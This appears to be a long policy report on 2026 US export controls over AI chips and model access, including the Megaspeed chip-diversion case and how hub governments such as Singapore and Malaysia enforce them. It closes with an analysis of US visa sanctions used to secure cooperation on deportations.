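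| Customer | OpenAI's location rule | Anthropic's ownership rule | The June order as written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northlake in Shenzhen | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Northlake's subsidiary in Singapore | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| A Singaporean company without Chinese owners | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| A Northlake subsidiary incorporated in Delaware | Allowed | Barred | Allowed, except for its foreign staff |

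The order was therefore both too broad and too narrow as a way to keep Chinese companies out. That was not its declared purpose, but the government could use the same kind of letter to do it, with a better definition.

### Is access to a model an export?

It is uncertain whether such a letter would survive in court. The letter was an individual notice that a company now needs a license, the same tool BIS could use against split chip rentals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds its legal basis weak. The letter invoked a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but it covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models served. The letter also relied on a power in the 2018 export control act to put interim controls on emerging technology.

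The larger difficulty is that the act regulates exports, which include sending controlled technology abroad and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. A Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that having potential access to a technology does not amount to a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The order had a stronger legal basis for any foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights, since access to the weights is probably a release.

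The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that selling a model's answers comes close to handing over the technology if customers can use them to rebuild much of the model's ability, a process called distillation. The counterargument in the Harvard Law Review is an analogy to software. With enough work, engineers can recover source code, which people can read, from object code, which computers run. Yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

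The analogy is convincing against an order that covers every foreign user, because hardly any of them are extracting anything. It would be less convincing against a letter that barred sales to one company already caught running millions of prompts, because extraction would then be more than a theoretical possibility. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis for restrictions, that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled item. But the June letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

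On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the main question.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

The government used a less formal method with OpenAI. On June 2 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this clause as ruling out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, but adds that the same section creates the government tests a mandatory system would need.

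OpenAI was then about to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to stagger the release, and Lutnick called its chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against releasing the model without approval from agencies other than the Commerce Department. From June 26, only about twenty vetted organizations had access, and OpenAI had told the government who they were. An internal memo reportedly described officials as approving access customer by customer. General release came on July 9, after a Commerce Department center finished its review. These details come from a Substack chronology by Okhodjaev, which also includes the White House's position that it had given no approval and that companies need none.

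OpenAI cooperated but said it did not believe that this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Several critics have concluded that the United States now licenses AI models without admitting it. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article (Conner, 2026), lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

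On paper, nothing happens to a company that refuses, and OpenAI broke no rule by choosing to wait. But the disclaimer in Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and the letter to Anthropic was based on export control law. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline, so it knew that the government had another way to stop a release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that the companies probably calculate that resisting would hurt them more than complying. That seems right for the summer of 2026, but one case is weak evidence that the government would use export controls against every company that refused.

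De Mooy proposes a public threshold that triggers a review, with the tests themselves kept secret, as the government has long done for encryption. The present system mainly affects when a restricted company gets a model. Northlake's subsidiary, like almost everyone else, could not get GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Once the general release began, OpenAI's location rule again determined which customers in Singapore could buy it.

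### The control on model weights

Until November 2026, the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights was the only part of the export regulations that covered models directly. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would take almost four months to perform that many. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control excluded weights that anyone can download and closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones. Exporting the remaining weights required a license for every destination, with a presumption of denial outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if the company had used certain American-controlled chips.

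The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* pointed out in July 2026 that the government could revive the control without notice or a new rule, because BIS had stopped enforcing the existing rule without deleting its text. The November repeal ended that possibility and also removed the extension to models trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight. The export regulations now contain no general license requirement written for model weights. Some narrower conditions remain. For example, cloud companies that receive H200-class chips under the January 2026 policy must promise not to transfer weights trained on those chips.

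The old control would not have stopped Northlake's subsidiary from opening an account, because an account gives no access to the weights. It affected where American companies could put copies of their models. A company that wants to answer Southeast Asian customers quickly may want its servers in Singapore or Malaysia, which would put the weights in a building that the hub's government can enter.

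The November chip rule also covers indirect access, so it may restrict some access to models. If OpenAI served Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary from rented chips in Malaysia, the data center might need a license once the computing power involved exceeded 12 million TPP. OpenAI could answer the same requests from Virginia without this license requirement. A model company that accepts Chinese-owned customers therefore has a reason to serve them from the United States, where the hub's government has no control over the servers.

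### What hub governments can contribute

OpenAI's location rule does not require help from the government of Singapore. Alibaba's subsidiary is in Singapore and has no reason to lie about its location, so a local prosecutor would have nothing to prosecute.

Anthropic needs to know who owns a customer to apply its rule, so a hub's company register and prosecutors could help somewhat. But Anthropic can also ask the customer or buy company data from commercial providers, and it can close an account as soon as it has doubts, long before a prosecutor could bring a case.

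A restriction based on nationality would need the most cooperation from foreign governments. Governments hold the records that prove a person's citizenship, and a company with access to them could have obeyed the June order without cutting off its American users. Few governments would open their identity records to a foreign company so that it could refuse service to their own citizens.

Because the companies need so little help from a hub's government, the government gains little bargaining power by refusing it. It cannot trade cooperation on model accounts for better treatment on chips, and it can lose access to the models itself. The June order cut off any Singaporean bank or ministry that used Fable 5, and Singapore's government had no say in it. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would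 hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on them.

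## What hub governments do and decline to do

Singapore and Malaysia have the longest public record on chips, the area where a hub government's help matters most. Singapore began by prosecuting buyers who lie to suppliers, and Malaysia began by controlling the chips that leave the country. The UAE has mostly negotiated terms for particular companies.

### Singapore

Singapore does not enforce *unilateral* export controls, which a country adopts on its own rather than under an international agreement. Someone who ships an Nvidia server from Singapore to China may therefore break American law without breaking any Singaporean export rule.

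Prosecutors in Singapore use fraud law instead. Dealers in servers with controlled chips usually ask buyers who will use them and where, because the dealers have to answer to BIS. Lying to a dealer to get the servers is a crime in Singapore whatever the American rules are. On February 26, 2025, police acting on an anonymous tip raided 22 locations, and the next day prosecutors charged three men over Dell and Supermicro servers in a case involving about $390 million. According to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, one of the men had allegedly named a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and companies with fraud and related offenses over server purchases.

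Fraud law only covers deception. A company deceives nobody if it truthfully tells its supplier that it will rent the chips to Northlake, and probably nobody if it meant what it said and changed its mind a year later. Prosecutors also have to prove that the declaration was false, which often means proving where the servers went after they left Singapore. K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said "We have no visibility beyond our borders" when he asked Malaysia and the United States for information in March 2025. Malaysia's trade minister said there was no evidence that the chips had ever reached the Malaysian data center named as their destination, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025).

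Singapore's government responds to conduct short of fraud with advice. In April 2025 it told companies to check their customers and take legal advice on controlled technology. It also said that it does not condone businesses using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025) quotes the government as adding, "This applies to all our trading partners." China also has export controls, including on rare earths, and a government that enforced US controls would find it hard to refuse to enforce China's, whereas Singapore can treat both countries alike if it punishes only dishonesty.

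Singapore also admits BIS inspectors. In November 2026, after BIS announced the new license requirement for Singapore, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong again offered to admit them. He added that the government tracks the chips in Singapore's own data centers and knows "exactly how they are deployed."

### Nvidia's Singapore revenue

Wong also cited 2025 figures that have often made Singapore look like a smuggling center. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips are in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

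Most of this gap has an ordinary explanation. Revenue is recorded by where the customer is billed, and the chips may be shipped elsewhere. If a cloud company with its regional headquarters in Singapore orders $100 million of servers for a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, the invoice goes to the Singapore office and the sale counts as Singaporean revenue, even though the servers go from a factory in Taiwan to Johor. Wong said that the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

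The figures can't show whether smuggling occurred, because they would look the same whether the servers stayed in Johor or went on to Shenzhen. They do show how little Wong's assurance covers. If the two percentages are roughly comparable, about 95 percent of the hardware billed to Singapore is in other countries, where Singapore doesn't track it, and even a complete inspection of Singapore's data centers would cover only the other 5 percent. For the rest, the Singaporean authorities have the invoices and the buyers' declarations, so the most useful thing they can do is prosecute false declarations.

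### Malaysia

In early 2025, Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment containing Nvidia chips and make sure the servers stayed in the data centers they were meant for. Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, set up a task force but warned, "Enforcement might sound easy, but it's not."

In June 2025, after reports that a Chinese company was training a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the trade ministry said that servers with these chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act. It said data centers could make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law. According to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance, probing Chinese firm’s alleged use of Nvidia AI* (2025), the ministry called itself neutral on unilateral sanctions but advised companies to obey foreign export controls to avoid becoming targets themselves.

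A month later the government began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia or through it. Today Headline's *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling* reports that exporters must also tell the authorities if they have reasonable grounds to suspect misuse. Smugglers will not apply for permits, but customs officers can now act against them for breaking Malaysian law.

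Malaysia's export rule for AI chips does not cover chips that stay in the country. MIDF, a Malaysian investment bank, told clients that the rule would have "zero impact" on data centers, according to The Sun Malaysia's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*. Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and has not required data centers to disclose who uses the chips.

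That began to change in November 2026, when Johari Abdul Ghani, the current trade minister, said data center operators should comply with the new American rule. On November 24 the government said it would advise all operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that BIS had just put on the Entity List. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) also describes a planned law that would make operators disclose their locations, largest customers, AI chip imports and electricity use.

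The law will come after the American rule's February deadline for existing services, as the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Johari acknowledged that his ministry does not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said in the same article that operators had never had to disclose such information and that most have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

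Some data center operators may not know who uses the chips they house. In *colocation*, the owner of a data center provides space, power and cooling, and a tenant brings its own servers. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor site belonging to the conglomerate YTL. YTL calls reports that its data centers helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". If the law required YTL to name its customers, it would name Speedmatrix, but Alibaba would be named only if tenants also had to name theirs.

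| Enforcement task | Singapore | Malaysia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control re-export | Does not enforce American controls | Has required permits since July 2025 |
| Share customer information | Tracks chips in its own data centers | Does not yet have the information; plans a disclosure law |
| Admit foreign inspectors | Yes | Offers to cooperate with foreign governments; its own officials visit data centers |
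| Prosecute false declarations | Yes, under fraud law | Wants evidence from abroad before it acts |
| Police remote use | No general rule | Advises data centers not to serve seven named companies |

### The UAE

The UAE agreed to security terms in exchange for chips. In May 2025, as part of a broader agreement on AI, it promised the United States to bring its security rules closer to American ones and guard against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

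The July 2026 exemption for approved recipients also applies company by company, and Holland & Knight notes that it covers only transactions in which every party is approved. If an approved company buys through an unapproved dealer, the purchase is not exempt. Because Washington can withdraw an approval, it can put pressure on G42 even if the Emirati government doesn't pass or enforce a law about Chinese customers.

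In exchange for the chips, the UAE gives up a good deal of control over its leading AI company, which has to become a "U.S. company" or seek approval again. Few governments would accept that condition. It is probably easier for the UAE to accept than it would be for Malaysia, because the UAE wants the chips largely for its own AI industry and its American partners, and would lose less by turning away Chinese customers.

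The terms for G42 do little about smaller traders, because a Dubai dealer who was never going to receive an approval does not risk losing one. By early 2025, a US Commerce Department inquiry had already tracked organized smuggling of AI chips from the UAE and Malaysia.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand has a legal framework for controlling strategic goods but has not fully put it into effect. Indonesia relies on what Maria Monica Wihardja, the ISEAS researcher, described to CNA as "scattered customs, import-export and sector-specific laws". Both governments would first need to give their officials rules they can enforce. But an Indonesian export law would not have affected INF Tech's rental of chips there, because the chips stayed in the country.

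Brazil is an unusual member of the group because few reported cases of diversion involve it. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that the United States included Brazil because its data center industry is expanding quickly and because the Chinese company Huawei runs cloud services there. The United States does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips.

The Brazilian government said the measure required authorization and was "not a ban", and it set up a task force under two ministers to study the effects. Officials are not very alarmed by the rule but have not ruled out contesting it or negotiating over it, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. They recognize that the United States largely controls the supply of these chips. Brazil also has a Chinese investor to consider, because a large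 data center complex linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is under construction in the state of Ceará.

American demands about sanctions are more sensitive in Brazil. In September 2026 a newspaper reported that American negotiators wanted Brazil to promise not to penalize banks for complying with US sanctions. Márcio Elias Rosa, the minister who now helps lead the task force on chips, denied that the talks had covered this. O Popular's *Ministro diz que governo federal não discutiu soberania com os EUA* quotes him as saying Brazil would never negotiate over anything except the defense of its own interests. A formal promise to police Chinese customers for Washington would probably meet the same resistance.

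### Investment, customers and sovereignty

Malaysia earns money from both the United States and China. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that the United States was its largest foreign investor, at about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore at about 38 billion each. People in the industry estimate that around half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the second finance minister's statement that Western firms dominate the large cloud facilities, unless Chinese demand is concentrated in other kinds of data center. If the estimate is roughly right, a ban on renting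 to Chinese-owned companies would empty many data centers, while requiring a permit for chips that leave the country costs Malaysia almost nothing by comparison.

Singapore has less at stake in Chinese rentals and more in its reputation. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, pointed out in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that about 6,000 American companies operate there and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all recently announced new activities. Wong said Singapore could manage a fall in transshipment and was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centers use. On November 17, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "trusted access". Singapore therefore has a good reason to help with inspections, but it would gain much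 less from policing what Malaysian data centers do with chips billed to Singapore.

Both governments object to enforcing rules they had no part in making. Their companies can obey every local law and still lose their chip supply because of a decision in Washington. The exemption for American companies strengthens the objection. "Two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore told The Business Times in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Singtel, the Singaporean telecommunications company, needs a license for its next chips even though it says its AI computing service is for Singapore only, while an American competitor there needs none.

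That unequal treatment weakens the American case for cooperation. When a hub government polices Chinese customers, local companies lose business and still need licenses. BIS can answer that the risk is different because it has legal authority over an American parent company and none over Singtel's. That justifies some difference in treatment, but Singtel still has no way to earn the exemption by behaving well.

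China adds pressure against enforcement. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the November rule "a typical example of economic coercion and extraterritorial application of the law" and promised "necessary measures", according to Veja's *O recado da China sobre nova restrição ao acesso a chips americanos*, which quotes him in Portuguese. Guo did not say what the measures would be, but a government that openly enforced the American rule against Chinese companies would have to expect some of them to be directed at it.

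### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is the best-documented test of how these governments work together. Its total assets rose from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to Singapore company records cited in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Its liabilities rose to nearly $3 billion, so liabilities financed almost all of the growth.

Some of that money came from Alibaba. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Apex received a claim on some of those companies' assets as security. The same person said such prepayments were common. Under the usual reading of the rules at the time, Alibaba could lawfully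 rent the chips.

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, that had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Investigators suspected that the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the buyers' declarations.

American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Singapore says it learned of their interest only on June 24, 2025, when BIS officials came to check on chips already delivered. HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February* (2026) describes the inspection as voluntary. Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, attended. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport.

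To prove a false declaration, the police needed records from outside Singapore, especially from Supermicro, the Californian company that had supplied servers. The home affairs ministry said Supermicro gave "limited cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Singapore asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but says it has received little. Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons to withhold information. American investigators may have wanted to protect their own case, but the lack of information weakened Singapore's.

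In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence of an offense over the declarations. They gave Huang a stern warning for inaccurate statements about her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport, and barred her from coming back. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the BIS inspections and has hired an American law firm to review its chips. American authorities suspect Huang of spying for China but have published no evidence, and Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

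Malaysia, where the servers went, did little in public for a long time. On November 10, 2026, Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country, and that it had cleared nobody. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, although Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information. Both statements can be true if Singapore's police asked informally, but in that case their request was not enough for Malaysia to investigate Speedmatrix.

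The US government was also slow to act. BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about two weeks after news broke of an alleged affair between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed on the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen".

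The Commerce Department has not explained the delay, but the likeliest reason is relations with China. Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms* carries a Reuters report from June 2026 that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. An interagency committee had already approved more than 100 companies for listing, but the administration was holding back the listings to avoid tension with Beijing. The report does not mention Megaspeed. House Democrats are looking into another possible reason, that Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case.

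The listing probably made little difference to Megaspeed's supply of chips, since American authorities say Nvidia had already put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, also criticized BIS for leaving out "Footnote 4", a marking that extends a listing to more foreign goods made with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* responds that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips made anywhere in the world.

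The listing had a clearer effect in Malaysia, which announced its warning to data centers the next day. The Malaysian government had been unwilling to act on suspicion, and Johari had said, "We cannot simply accuse." An official American list gave the government names to act on, which it could have had months earlier. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips, but this denial does not cover renting them.

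BIS also listed Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary under Malaysia. The Malaysian ministry replied that no such company operates in Malaysia. The list had no entry for Indonesia, whose government could have inspected the subsidiary.

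## Visa cut-offs as a way to win a government's cooperation

When BIS reviews a chip license for Malaysia or one of the other four listed countries, it now considers how well that country's government cooperates. It is too early to know whether this pressure works. The United States has a longer record of using pressure over deportations, which also depend on foreign governments that cooperate only partly. It cannot deport someone unless the home country confirms the person's nationality, issues a travel document and lets the person in. Some governments do this slowly, or only for certain people. Section 243(d) of the 1952 Immigration and Nationality Act allows the United States to respond by withholding visas.

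The problem became more urgent in 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Zadvydas v. Davis* that the government generally cannot detain a deportee for more than six months if removal is unlikely in the foreseeable future. After the ruling, a foreign government could cause a detainee's release inside the United States by not answering requests. Ragsdale (2016), then deputy director of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), told a House committee that the agency had released thousands of people for this reason, many of them with criminal convictions.

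### The procedure

ICE rates countries twice a year. Since 2017 it has looked at how long a country takes to issue travel documents, whether the country interviews people to establish their identity, and how many detainees ICE has to release compared with the number it deports. ICE makes allowances for disasters and poor record-keeping. The worst rating is "uncooperative" or "recalcitrant". Countries that cooperate partly get the next worst, "at risk of non-compliance".

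Several diplomatic steps come between a bad rating and sanctions. Under a 2011 agreement, ICE and the State Department first send a formal diplomatic request, then meet the country's ambassador, and then consider giving notice that they intend to withhold visas. If they go ahead, the secretary of homeland security notifies the secretary of state that the country refuses or unreasonably delays returns. In 2017 the State Department had 30 days from that point to choose the penalties, according to The Washington Times (2017).

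Under the law, the secretary of state "shall" stop issuing immigrant visas, nonimmigrant visas or both. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Invokes Visa Sanctions under Section 243(d) of the INA* (2016) concludes that this makes some sanction mandatory once the notice arrives. In practice the State Department limits sanctions to particular types of visa and applicant, though it is less clear whether the law allows this. An order can also include later steps. In an example from the State Department's *Refusal Procedures for Visas* (2019), the department first stops issuing visas for personal travel to a country's ministers and, if nothing improves after six months, stops issuing student visas to their family members. Most sanctions have been very narrow. Between 1996 and April 2019 they affected 318 applicants from ten countries, while millions of other people from those countries received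 visas.

While an order is in force, consular officers keep processing applications but withhold the visa even if the applicant qualifies. The applicant cannot appeal or get the fee back. Sanctions end when the secretary of homeland security reports that the country has accepted its nationals. Officers then reopen the suspended applications, usually without a new fee.

A visa sanction binds only the consulates in the sanctioned country, so a Cambodian official who lives in Paris can still apply there. The State Department's *Discontinuation of Visa issuance under INA 243(d)* (2023) lets officers decline applications from people who travel to another country just to avoid the sanction, and transfer their cases to the consulate where it applies.

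### Guyana and The Gambia

The first use of visa sanctions after the Cold War was also the most successful. In 2001 the United States wanted to deport 113 Guyanese in its custody who had criminal convictions, and repeated diplomatic requests had failed. Within two months of the sanctions, Guyana issued travel documents for 112 of them, and the United States lifted the sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration* (2020). Guyana knew exactly which people it had to accept, and it could complete the task.

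The United States did not use the power again until October 2016, when it stopped visas for Gambian government employees and their families. The Gambian embassy said it quickly issued the documents ICE had asked for. By May 2017 ICE had taken The Gambia off its uncooperative list, but The Washington Times (2017) noted that the visa penalty remained. It lasted until December 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

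### The sanctions of 2017 to 2020

In September 2017 the Trump administration sanctioned Cambodia, Eritrea, Guinea and Sierra Leone, and added five more countries by June 2020. ICE publishes how many people it removes to each country by fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The 2017 sanctions took effect about two weeks before fiscal 2018 began, so for those four countries the first two columns roughly show removals before and after the sanctions.

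| Country | Sanctions began | Who lost access to visas | Removals 2017 | Removals 2018 | Removals 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Gambia | October 2016 | Government employees and their families | 56 | 111 | 124 |
| Cambodia | September 2017 | Senior foreign ministry officials and their families | 29 | 110 | 80 |
| Eritrea | September 2017 | All business and tourist visitors | 41 | 62 | 49 |
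| Guinea | September 2017 | Government officials and their immediate families | 88 | 219 | 102 |
| Sierra Leone | September 2017 | Foreign ministry and immigration officials | 44 | 79 | 86 |
| Burma | July 2018 | Certain officials | 10 | 40 | 29 |
| Laos | July 2018 | Certain officials, and a wider group from 2020 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Ghana | January 2019 | Certain officials | 305 | 243 | 203 |
| Pakistan | April 2019 | Certain officials | 177 | 235 | 202 |
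| All countries | | | 226,119 | 256,085 | 267,258 |

Removals to the four countries rose from 202 to 470 in a year, while all removals rose by 13 percent. But the increase had started before the sanctions. Eritrea took back only 13 people in 2016, according to The Washington Times (2019), so more than half of its rise came before the sanctions began. The newspaper also reports that removals to Guinea rose by more than 1,200 percent from 2016 to 2018, which implies about 16 removals in 2016. Guinea was therefore already taking back five times as many people when the sanctions began.

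Removals also rose to the nine uncooperative countries, counting Hong Kong, that the United States did not sanction in September 2017. They went from 871 to 1,515, an increase of 74 percent. Cuba accounts for almost half of the additional removals, and ICE attributes Cuba's improvement to diplomacy. Removals to the four sanctioned countries rose more, by 133 percent, so the sanctions may well have had some effect. The numbers are too small to say how much, since a single charter flight can carry about fifty people.

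Cambodia is the most convincing of the four cases. A 2002 agreement on returns broke down in 2017, and the two governments reached a new one in early 2018, a few months after the sanctions, according to NumbersUSA's *Recalcitrant Countries Accepting More Criminal Repatriates*. NumbersUSA campaigns for lower immigration, but ICE's figures also show the jump in removals that it reports.

The later cases are weaker evidence that visa sanctions win cooperation. Removals to Burma peaked in fiscal 2018, when sanctions applied for less than three months, and fell in the first full year of sanctions. Ghana took back fewer people in the year it was sanctioned than in the year before, but the United States still lifted the sanctions in January 2020. The number of people Laos took back barely changed, and in April 2020 the United States imposed a second, broader round of sanctions on it, which *Beyond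 Recalcitrant* (Cadman, 2020) describes as a rare step.

Even successful visa sanctions cleared only a small part of the deportation backlog. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security counted 2,137 Guineans in the United States with final deportation orders. ICE removed 219 people to Guinea in the following year, about a tenth of that number. After the United States lifted the sanctions in August 2018, removals fell to 102 and then, according to ICE, to 44 in fiscal 2020. The pandemic explains part of the drop to 44, but not the earlier drop to 102.

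### From 23 uncooperative countries to 12

The September 2017 visa sanctions cannot have caused the fall in the number of uncooperative countries that supporters of such sanctions often cite. PolitiFact's *Trump administration places visa sanctions on 4 countries not taking back nationals* correctly reports that ICE considered 23 countries uncooperative in May 2016 and 12, counting Hong Kong, in September 2017. But the number had already reached 12 in ICE's April 2017 assessment, according to its internal memo *Update on the Removal Cooperative Initiative* (2017).

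The names on the lists show how little the fall has to do with sanctions. A comparison of the 23 countries that ICE (2016) named for January 2016 with the 2017 list in NumbersUSA's *ICE Releases Updated List of Recalcitrant Countries* gives this result:

| Change between the two lists | Number of countries |
| --- | --- |
| Left the uncooperative list | 16 |
| of these, moved only to "at risk" | 12 |
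| of these, sanctioned before they left | 1 (The Gambia) |
| Stayed on it | 7 |
| Joined it | 5 |

ICE also changed its method. An ICE official told The Washington Times that the older lists were based on a general sense of each country, while the newer ones used specific measures. Some countries' status may have changed for this reason alone.

The best defense of the policy is that a threat can work without being carried out. President Trump's January 2017 order told the government to use section 243(d). Eight months earlier, nobody could have been sure that the government would use it. Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors tighter immigration limits, argued that the threat achieved far more than the Obama administration's diplomatic letters. On this view, the fifteen countries that improved without being sanctioned are evidence for the policy.

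Iraq is a good test of this argument. ICE took it off the list largely because it had promised to cooperate better. Iraq made that promise after Trump's first travel ban, which had covered Iraqis, so a threat to visas probably played some part. But in its memo, ICE credited American officials' decision to bypass Iraq's unresponsive embassy in Washington and take their requests directly to the foreign ministry in Baghdad. Removals to Iraq then fell from 61 in fiscal 2017 to 48 in 2018, partly because an American court had stopped many of them.

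Cooperation won by diplomacy without sanctions has not always lasted either. Bond (2016), then the State Department's head of consular affairs, cited Bangladesh, Pakistan and Laos as countries that diplomacy had brought off the list. The United States sanctioned Laos in 2018 and Pakistan in 2019. ICE's count of uncooperative countries also rose again, from nine at the end of 2017 to 13 in June 2020, after several more rounds of sanctions.

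The department's inspector general found in 2019 that ICE's ratings were "not completely reliable" (The Washington Times, 2019). DHS OIG's *ICE Faces Barriers in Timely Repatriation of Detained Aliens* (2019) recommended improving the figures ICE uses for visa sanctions. Unreliable ratings are a serious weakness because these ratings are used to help decide who is sanctioned and are also the main evidence that sanctions work.

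### China, Cuba and the cases since 2025

The United States did not impose visa sanctions on China or Cuba, the countries that caused it the most trouble over deportations. At the start of 2019, more than 40,000 people were awaiting deportation to China and nearly 38,000 to Cuba. Bond had told Congress that both governments control their citizens' foreign travel and might not care about losing visas. She also said that Chinese visitors spent more than $29 billion in the United States in 2015, and that a sanctioned country could retaliate over trade or police cooperation. The United States has therefore mostly sanctioned small countries with little ability to retaliate.

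Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has used visas much more aggressively. An executive order called for sanctions under section 243(d) "to the maximum extent permitted by law", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14159 § 13 directs DOS and DHS to use maximum sanctions*. Days later, President Gustavo Petro of Colombia turned back two deportation flights that he had authorized, and the United States suspended visas at its embassy in Bogotá. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) reports that visas resumed after Petro accepted the flights. Trump had also threatened steep tariffs, so Petro's reversal cannot be credited to the visa suspension alone.

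In the same year the United States revoked the visas of South Sudan's nationals and blocked new ones in a dispute over the return of deportees. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Secretary of State Revokes, Blocks Visas for Nationals of South Sudan* suggests that the move was really meant as a message to China. Congress has also made it harder for the State Department to refrain from visa sanctions. Since January 2025, according to NAFSA, an association for international education, a state's attorney general can sue the secretary of state for failing to impose them if the state can show harm of more than $100.

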